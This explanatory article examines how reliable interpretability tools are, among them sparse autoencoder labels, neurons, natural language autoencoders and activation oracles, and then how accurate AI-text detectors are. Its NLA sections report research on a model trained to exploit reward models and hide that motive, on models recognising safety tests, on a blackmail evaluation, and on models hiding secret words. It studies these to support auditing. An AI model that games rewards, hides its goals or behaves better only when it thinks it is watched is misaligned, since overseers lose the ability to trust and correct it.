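The same study provides one of the better defenses of SAEs. Features from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while features from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they were more abstract. The label score did not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which label scores did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one, and in which SAEs found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. In their own results, the gap between trained and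 random models narrowed as the models grew, which is discouraging for dashboards of commercial models.

### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested many points in the brain, and some will look significant by chance unless the analysis corrects for the number of tests.

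*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of AI models have the same problem and a deeper one. The number of features alone makes chance findings likely. If a company tests each of the Gemma SAEs' 73,728 features for a correlation with customer complaints at the usual 5% level, about 3,700 will pass even if none is related to complaints. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that none of the usual ways of validating features controls the share of false discoveries.

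Correcting for the number of tests would fix that, but there is a deeper problem. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. Two SAEs trained from different random starts might both score well even though most of their features differ. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an SAE's functional behavior doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible. More careful statistics won't show which dashboard is right when the evidence fits them equally well.

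*Dead Salmons* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions the explanation is supposed to answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure a wrong answer. The best explanation e is then the one that minimizes

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e predicts)

where D is the size of the error. For a dashboard, a question might be "What happens to the answer if we switch off this feature?" The allowed explanations would be short labels, and D would be the difference between the predicted change and the actual one. If every label has a large error, short labels aren't good enough for the job. If very different labels have equally small errors, the dashboard should show all of them, or the researchers should ask harder questions.

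The estimate also needs a margin of error and an explicit baseline to beat, such as the same model with random weights, a half-trained copy, or the real model with shuffled labels. Each baseline tests something different. For example, beating a random model shows that training mattered, but not that the label is right. If the real result beats all of 20 randomized ones, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one chip to train an SAE, so 20 random versions would take about 240 hours, which a company selling a dashboard could presumably afford.

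One objection is that explanations should be judged by whether they help with concrete tasks. *Dead Salmons* accepts this as a goal but replies that a usefulness test without a baseline can also mislead. For example, an SAE with mostly random decoder directions also passed a causal editing test. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

### Whether features predict or change behavior

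If switching a feature off changes the model's answer in the way its label suggests, that is better evidence for the label than a label score. Goodfire reports that it meaningfully changed Llama 3's outputs by adjusting labeled features, while limiting damage to the model's performance.

Users need to pick the right features, though. They usually look for features whose activity correlates with a behavior, then edit those features to change it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that correlations generally can't determine what an edit will do, because ordinary text may never push the activations in the direction of the edit. In one example, which they chose after seeing the results, Gemma completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Removing the feature that one such method ranked first barely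 changed this, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%.

A better method is to calculate the gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in the activations. When removing a feature made the answer more or less likely, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases. Predictions from correlations were right in only 17–35%, probably in part because they often predicted no change.

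This helps people who want to use SAE features to control a model, and a dashboard could show these measured effects next to each label. It is weaker evidence that the labels are true, because a gradient can predict the effect of a small push in any direction, including a random, unlabelled one.

SAEs have a mixed record at best against simpler methods. Chanin cites studies in which prompting steered models better than SAE features did, and ordinary classifiers detected concepts better. Chanin also found that one kind of probing test tracks the true quality of SAEs on synthetic data reasonably well, but two other popular tests failed badly. One of them ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin couldn't check label scores, which users are most likely to see on a dashboard, in this way because synthetic features have no meaning for a label to describe.

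### Are neurons good enough without an SAE?

Researchers adopted SAEs because they thought individual neurons were too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

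In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped establish this view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mostly wrong. The essay estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% aren't yet understood. Many seemingly unrelated jobs grew out of each other during training. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

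*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, followed in November. In it, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A judge given a description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, so an overly broad description, such as "legal text" for a lease feature, could still score well. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

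Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 was active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. In both cases it added the name John, for the program John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. The neuron's automatic label didn't mention John.

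*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested the use of neurons for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because someone can know what each part does without knowing how the parts work together. Anthropic's researchers also don't all describe neurons in the same way. As recently as August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) gave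 the standard view that neurons mix several features in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

Somebody would also have to read many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons must stay active on each token to keep the predictions of 23 open models almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, this number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

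The neuron findings weaken the case for training an SAE for a dashboard at all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Neurons are also part of the model, so they don't change when somebody retrains an SAE, and using them introduces no reconstruction error. A vendor whose dashboard relies on learned features should at least show that those features do better than the neurons, which need no training.

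But switching to neurons wouldn't validate the labels. Neuronpedia already covers millions of neurons, and their automatic labels can have the same faults as labels for features. Someone who read only about when the John neuron is active would not learn what it does. Even with good labels, a screen showing the ten most active neurons would leave out nearly all of the 286,000 that a large model needs for a single token.

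## Plain-language descriptions of a model's internal state tested for truth

Users shown a screen of feature or neuron labels have to work out what the labels mean together. An activation verbalizer is meant to do this for them by writing a few short paragraphs about a single activation. Anthropic published a paired verbalizer and reconstructor in May 2026 and calls the pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Anyone can read the descriptions, but some readers have no way to tell whether they are true.

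### How Anthropic trains an NLA

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation h in a place where its prompt would normally have a word, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only z and produces its own estimate of the activation, AR(z). Training adjusts both models to minimize

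loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

over a large collection of activations and the descriptions that the verbalizer writes for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

An untrained copy writes nonsense about activations, so the verbalizer and reconstructor first need a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Both models train on these guesses, which typically brings their score to 0.3 or 0.4. The main training then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, which raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. In some early runs without the warm start,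 the text became garbled even as the scores rose.

Opus 4.5 sees only the text, never the activations. The verbalizer's first idea of what an activation contains therefore comes from another model's guesswork.

### Why a false description can score well

The loss never compares a description with the truth. If a verbalizer writes "Spain" whenever the text is about Portugal and "Portugal" whenever it is about Spain, the reconstructor can learn the swap, and the score will then be as good as if every description were correct.

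Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective does not require a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) similarly argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly, and that the training tests only for the information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately rather than the description as a whole.

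The two models could also have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meanings of the words. This doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because a false description keeps its meaning when it is paraphrased or translated.

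A later experiment on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B tested how much the truth of the descriptions depends on the warm start. The researchers trained one NLA in the normal way. For another, they told Claude to write guesses that were related to each text but entirely false. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 split the two verbalizers' descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and grade each claim against the text:

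| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after all training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after all training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counts as "plausible" here if it fits the text, because nobody knows whether it fits the model's computation. After the main training, the two NLAs explained almost the same share of the variance. But the training made the claims of the NLA with the false start only slightly more plausible, and it made the normal NLA's claims less plausible.

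An NLA can reach 0.68 with so few plausible claims partly because the descriptions still contain some correct information about the text. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, even when told to write only falsehoods. When the researchers trained an NLA on just the last paragraph of Claude's normal guesses, which is about that word, it reached 0.67. The false claims, like the swapped countries, may also vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn.

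Training does remove material that carries no information, because it wastes space in the description. In another version, every warm-start guess ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer had stopped writing this by the time the main training was 12% complete. But a falsehood can survive training if it changes with the text.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model, a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own setup for that model, and a language model as the grader. Nobody who wanted a working NLA would start it on deliberate falsehoods, so the 0.7% is weak evidence about the NLAs people actually use. The tenfold difference in how often two verbalizers' claims fit the text matters more for those NLAs, because the two had nearly the same variance explained. If a vendor publishes only variance explained, buyers can't tell how often the tool's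 claims fit the text.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a reconstructor can tell a description from a slightly falsified copy, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 conversations. In each comparison, the description whose reconstruction came closer to the real activation won. The verbalizer's own description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against copies with one claim changed, it won only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%), compared with 50% for guessing. Changing one claim made the reconstruction worse by 0.06 degrees on average, compared with almost 24 degrees for substituting a description of another activation.

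Denamganaï had to treat the verbalizer's own description as the true one, which is a weakness. If the original claim was already false, replacing it with another falsehood shouldn't make much difference, and verbalizers for this model seem to make a lot of false claims. Still, the result fits Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that deleting true claims from descriptions hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, though that effect was too noisy for checking individual claims.

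### How many of the claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the claims that could be checked against the text and judged them. According to the Qwen2.5-7B study, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about entities, such as a named person, and 24% of claims about details, such as a quotation. A claim that the text mentions a particular king, for example, is therefore probably wrong. The Opus 4.6 verbalizer was far more accurate than the one for Qwen2.5-7B, although it explained less variance (0.61 against 0.70). The two studies used different graders, so the size of the accuracy gap is uncertain.

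Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. A reader is less likely to question a mistake like this than one unrelated to the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in a claim when it recurs in the descriptions of neighboring tokens, because recurring claims were more often true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more training of the same kind probably won't lower it.

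In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce false claims in descriptions of Qwen3-8B's internal state by rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones, as judged by a language model. When they did this throughout training, false claims became rarer, but apparently because the descriptions became vaguer. For example, one text announced a Korean language program's event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The verbalizer trained without the extra reward placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with it described an academic event in a "likely university setting".

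Applying the reward only briefly, at the end of training, worked better: it made the checkable claims substantially more accurate with little added vagueness, though the verbalizer became worse at detecting concepts researchers had injected into the activations. A lower rate of false claims is therefore an improvement only if the descriptions remain as specific as before.

All these rates are for claims that anybody could check by reading the text. People use a verbalizer for claims that can't be checked that way, such as a claim that the model suspects a trick. Nobody has a comparable error rate for those, and the evidence about them is indirect.

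### Findings that other methods confirmed

Some of that indirect evidence is good. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions had mentioned Russian well before the reply, and before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The same thing happened in four other transcripts with four other languages, and mentions of unrelated languages stayed near zero. Anthropic's researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

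Researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. A separate method, which traces how features influence an answer, supported this account.

The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behavior would change. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. When this change was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often wrote "mouse" or "house", although the edit worked only about half the time. This shows that at least part of the description corresponded to something the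 model was using. It doesn't show that the rest of the description was accurate, including the white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the text.

Anthropic chose to publish these cases, and they don't show how many of the verbalizer's leads were unproductive. An auditor would want that number before deciding how much time to spend on the next lead.

#### Readings of test awareness

Anthropic also uses the verbalizer to look for signs that a model recognizes a safety test without saying so. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. There is no reference standard for this unstated recognition, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions in three ways that should raise or lower it, and checked whether the verbalizer's readings changed in the same direction.

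The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grading model found test awareness in any of the 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

Anthropic first compared tests with real use. It reports signs that the model was aware of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never mentioned a test, and on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In real conversations on claude.ai, the figure was under 1%. The researchers then pushed the model's activations toward or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the readings rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more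 realistic. The readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

It would be surprising to get all three results if the descriptions had nothing to do with test awareness, but each result has other possible explanations. Real use and realistic rewrites contain different text from the original tests, so a verbalizer that only inferred from the topic that a passage came from a test would produce the same pattern. Pushing the activations avoids that problem, but it puts the test-related direction into the activations that the verbalizer reads. Its success shows that the verbalizer can detect the direction when it is present, but is weaker evidence of how often it is present naturally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warn that a verbalizer could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

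They also warn against reading the percentages literally. A reading of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. The rule that one flagged description out of 50 is enough to count is arbitrary, and it lets the grader's false flags add up.

The verbalizer can also underreport awareness. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, it found awareness less often than the model stated it in writing. This was partly because it described only 50 tokens of a response that runs to thousands, but even descriptions of tokens next to the written statement didn't mention the awareness. Describing every token is rarely feasible because each description takes about 500 tokens to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

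#### Auditing agents

The best evidence that NLAs are useful comes from a task with a known answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned from invented research documents that reward models give such recipes higher scores. It had also learned to hide this motive. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered the motive.

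Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even with other interpretability tools. This comparison comes closer to testing utility than any of the previous section's evidence on feature labels, because it measures whether an investigator does better with the tool.

The agents still failed at least 85% of the time. When they could search only the training data that contained the invented documents, they did well by searching alone, and the NLA added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned many of the model's odd habits but never the reward models behind them. Somebody auditing a model with an unknown problem wouldn't know in advance which layer to use.

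### Do the descriptions say more than the text does?

A verbalizer is itself a language model with plenty of general knowledge. If it can recover the input text from an activation, it might use that knowledge to infer answers about the target model from the text.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier verbalizers, LIT and Patchscopes. On a standard set of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, LIT averaged 64% with access to Llama 3.1 8B's activations, and Patchscopes scored 38%. Llama also averaged 64% when the researchers gave it only the text and the question. A good score on such questions therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has read anything beyond the input.

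The researchers then trained a target model on biographies of invented people, with details such as their favorite foods and sports. The answers could only come from the target model's internals, and both verbalizers scored 0% on all six attributes. The researchers also tried the reverse, using a verbalizer trained on the biographies and a target model that wasn't. A faithful description of the target should have scored 0%, but the verbalizers gave the answers from the biographies 12% to 50% of the time. Some of this was probably luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes was counted as correct if any of its many outputs contained the answer. The rest seems to come from the verbalizer's own knowledge rather than the target's.

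These scores come from small models and older methods, so they don't apply to NLAs, but the same problem of interpretation does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers to show that their descriptions became more informative during training, and they note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five.

Tests with secret words provide stronger evidence because the text doesn't contain the answer. Researchers train a model to give hints about a word without writing it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave an NLA the difference between such a model's activations and those of the original model. The NLA's descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested.

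Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model has but can't readily report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language, either from the text or from NLA descriptions of a few activations. The model did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways they asked. This is evidence in favor of NLAs, but some of the improvement may come from training, since this NLA's warm start used another model's guesses about text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B, so a stronger model is the better choice for a user who only wants to know who wrote something.

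NLAs have done worse at explaining why a model gave a particular answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, and tested whether the descriptions revealed which wrong answers the hint had caused. Performance stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They cite a study in which several such tools, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behavior. The activations may contain little information about what causes a model's behavior. If so, better verbalizers wouldn't help, and people would learn more by editing the prompt and rerunning the model.

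Longer training sometimes made the descriptions less useful for identifying a book's period and for showing how the model had solved a math problem, even though the reconstructions kept getting better. Someone who chose between versions by variance explained would have picked a worse one for those purposes.

### Activation oracles and their confidence

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions about activations the user supplies, such as "What is the secret word?" Asking a question is more convenient than searching through descriptions, but it can lead the oracle to invent a fitting answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change scores by 10% in either direction.

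An oracle that signaled when it was unsure would be safer to use. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles with 20 secret words and 6,000 samples for each method. When the oracles answered freely, they were right 22% to 43% of the time, well above the 5% they could have reached without the activations, so their answers did draw on information in the activations.

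Asking the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 was useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. One oracle answered "100" almost every time, and another gave higher scores on average when it was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the answers agreed worked much better. A correct answer had higher agreement than an incorrect one 72% to 89% of the time.

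Making the oracle choose from a list of the 20 words worked best, raising accuracy to between 53% and 65%. Many of its wrong answers without the list were generic words like "secret" or "password", which the list ruled out. But an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no such list.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, filtered an oracle's answers by how often repeated samples agreed. On a secret-word task, the oracle's answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the answers that at least 80% of ten samples agreed on raised this to 94.3%, but left just 19.4% of the items. Out of 100 items, the user would see about 19 answers, 18 of them right, and would lose roughly 28 that the oracle could have gotten right. That is a good trade if a wrong answer would do serious harm. The researchers' improved training also reduced invented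 details, but they say that their oracles "still hallucinate frequently".

Agreement among an oracle's answers can't reveal an error that it makes every time. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found one way such errors can arise. They trained models based on Qwen3-8B to hide a word, then trained oracles on those models' activations, expecting each oracle to become a specialist in its own model. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle gave the exact hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different hidden word did so 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same hidden word did so only 35% of the time.

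A simple classifier could still identify the word from the oracle's activations, but the oracle didn't output it and often assigned more confidence to a different word. One possible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore traces of the word because they were present throughout training but never helped answer a question.

The study covered one model and five words, and the effect was weaker when the models had learned to refuse direct questions about their secret. The effect also doesn't always occur, since Anthropic's NLA for the chocolate-loving model started as a copy of that model and still revealed the hidden motive. But a company that adapts an oracle to its own model should test it on known secrets to check that it hasn't become worse at finding them.

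### Neuronpedia's labels and scores

Neuronpedia has a public demo of Anthropic's NLAs for Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, and an API that lets other software request descriptions. By default, each user can make 120 requests an hour for up to 16 tokens each, which allows up to 1,920 descriptions an hour.

The site uses the NLAs for tasks that they weren't trained for. Lin and Chanin label SAE features with the verbalizer, and they also built three ways to score labels written by other language models. The first passes the label through the reconstructor and measures how closely the result matches the feature's direction. The scores were almost always very bad, so they rate this method "Works Poorly". The second compares the label's meaning with that of the verbalizer's description, and they rate it "Works Okay". The third, which they rate "Works Okay+", uses only the last paragraph of the description,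 because for these particular NLAs that paragraph happens to be about the token itself.

This kind of score measures whether two language models agree about a feature. An overly broad label still scores well if both models give it, and a correct label scores badly if the verbalizer invents something. At least five models contribute to the score: Gemma, the SAE, the model that wrote the label, the verbalizer, and the model that compares the two texts. Errors can accumulate across these steps, and nobody has measured how often the whole chain is right. An easy first test would be to compute the same scores for deliberately wrong labels, or for random directions in place of features.

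Lin and Chanin tell readers more about the weaknesses of their work than most commercial vendors tell their customers. They call the work "super unscientific", advise taking it with a "massive block of salt", and describe the last-paragraph method as "extremely hacky". They also warn that NLAs confabulate, and ask readers to contribute reliable tests and a proper write-up of why the labeling works.

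The warnings are in a blog post, however, and the descriptions and scores can be passed on without them. Suppose a company uses the API to build a monitoring product for businesses that run Gemma. Its software requests descriptions of a few tokens from each conversation, and a language model condenses them into one line: "The assistant suspected that the customer was lying." The original description may have said this once, in a paragraph with two invented quotations that would have made a careful reader suspicious. The summary omits the quotations because they are irrelevant, which removes the best visible sign that the description was unreliable.

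The manager who reads that line has never heard of Neuronpedia and can't check the claim against the conversation, because it is about something the model didn't say. Consumers' raw DNA files also came with disclaimers, yet reports built from those files still alarmed people about variants they didn't have. The manager is more likely to see a warning if it is part of the result, such as a count of how many neighboring tokens and repeated samples gave the same reading, though that count would show only that the verbalizer was consistent, not that the reading was true.

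## Products on sale: an enforcement case and independent audits

Researchers who build activation verbalizers usually warn readers about false descriptions, while companies that sell AI tools are more likely to advertise an accuracy figure. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged one such figure from Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI.

### A detector sold as 98.3% accurate

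Workado said on its website that its detector could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a text was written by a person or by a model such as ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude or Bard. It also said the detector had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. Anyone could try it for free, and for about a year unlimited use cost $49 a month.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado didn't build, train or fine-tune the model behind the product. The model came from Hugging Face, a public repository, where students in Norway had posted it after an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-generated academic text. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Sivesind and Winje report in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* that it was 98.2% accurate on such abstracts. The students had posted twelve models, some of them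 trained on Wikipedia articles, but Workado's product used one that wasn't.

The students also published results for non-academic text, which is mostly what Workado's customers submitted. Their best accuracy there was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts:

| | Research abstracts | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 74.5% |
| Sensitivity | 99.7% | 53.2% |
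| Specificity (calculated) | about 97% | about 96% |

The specificities are based on the assumptions that half the texts in each test were AI-written and that both non-academic figures come from the same test. If those assumptions are right, the model was about as unlikely as before to mislabel human writing as AI-written, but it missed nearly half of the AI text.

The 53% is therefore a detection rate, though people often quote it as the detector's overall accuracy. In a statement quoted by the National Law Review, the FTC itself gave 53% as the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content". An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", but a coin toss would wrongly flag half of all human writing, and this model apparently flagged about 4%. Still, many of Workado's customers were marketers who wanted to know whether their AI-written copy would pass as human. Misses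 were the error that mattered to them, and the detector would have wrongly reassured them almost half the time.

The complaint doesn't describe any test of the finished product, which highlighted individual sentences in red, orange or green. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for those highlights.

The final order, issued on August 21, 2025, bars Workado from claiming how well its AI-detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. The FTC's *Decision and Order* also requires Workado to keep records of its testing, including the test data, the steps it took to keep training examples out of the tests, and its reasons for thinking that the test material suits the expected use. Workado must email its subscribers about the settlement and file a compliance report after one year, then annually for three more years. The order lasts 20 years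 and includes no payment. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the commissioners approved the order 3–0, according to the FTC.

Workado can keep selling the same detector, and the FTC's order requires only that it have sufficient and timely evidence for its accuracy claims. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* says the company must retest and update its software whenever it makes such a claim, but the order doesn't require this. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing as well, but it declined because it considered the evidence requirement enough.

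Customers may never see that evidence. In May 2025, the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) described a stricter draft order that would have required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. The final order doesn't contain the "Public Statement" provision that its definitions still mention.

### The detectors of 2023

When Workado was selling its detector, most of the alternatives performed poorly too. A 2023 study of 14 tools, cited by the publication Indicator, found them "neither accurate nor reliable". OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 that, by its own figures, caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. The company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

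In the best-known study from that year, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English-language exam. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they rarely flagged essays by American eighth-graders. In total, 98% of the TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one detector. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) wrongly attributes that 98% to a single detector, which overstates the worst detector's error rate.

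Many of those detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict each word. Language models tend to write predictable text, and so do people with a small vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the word choice in the TOEFL essays, the average false-positive rate fell to 12%.

### How often current detectors accuse people

The leading commercial detectors have improved a lot since then. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews. With a cut-off of 0.5 on each detector's scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged none of the passages as AI-written, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%.

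Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions available in June 2026. It compared 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 published authors with passages from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote some passages from a basic prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. It wrote others from a prompt containing five passages by one of the authors and an instruction to imitate the style.

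| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plain AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Style-imitating AI passages missed | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

These are very good results for human writing and plain AI text, but they don't prove that the false-positive rate is zero. If the passages were independent, a detector with a true rate of 0.6% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 495. The passages came in groups of five per author, so the uncertainty is larger. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false flags were on fiction, where it flagged 10% of the human passages. A magazine that used it to screen short stories would therefore wrongly flag human work much more often than the overall rate of 4%.

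All of this human writing was public, and the detectors may have been trained on some of it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, mostly avoid this problem by using private documents. They ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. Three of the six admissions cycles had deadlines before ChatGPT's release or one day after it, so practically every flag in those cycles was false.

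GPTZero flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of those early essays, depending on the year, when the researchers counted only high-confidence "AI" verdicts. Each applicant had submitted five essays, and 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants had at least one flagged. The rate per applicant was about five times the rate per essay, as expected if the errors were mostly independent. Pangram flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of applicants.

Both detectors can also return a "mixed" verdict for text they judge to be part human and part AI. When the researchers counted these verdicts as accusations, Pangram's false-positive rate rose to 6–12% of applicants, and GPTZero's to 3–4%. A university that forbids any use of AI might well treat "mixed" as proof of a violation, and would then accuse far more innocent people than the detectors' headline error rates indicate.

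Before the main analysis, the researchers removed leftover formatting, headers and essay questions from the text. This changed the verdict for 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to non-AI. Some of the original verdicts may have been right, but an admissions office that uploads whole documents shouldn't expect the study's error rates.

By 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. If it still flagged about 0.8% of applicants who hadn't used AI, its average for the early years, then fewer than 1% of the flagged applicants were wrongly flagged. At the same error rate, in a program where only 2% of applicants used AI, more than a quarter of flagged applicants would be wrongly flagged, even if the detector caught everyone who used AI.

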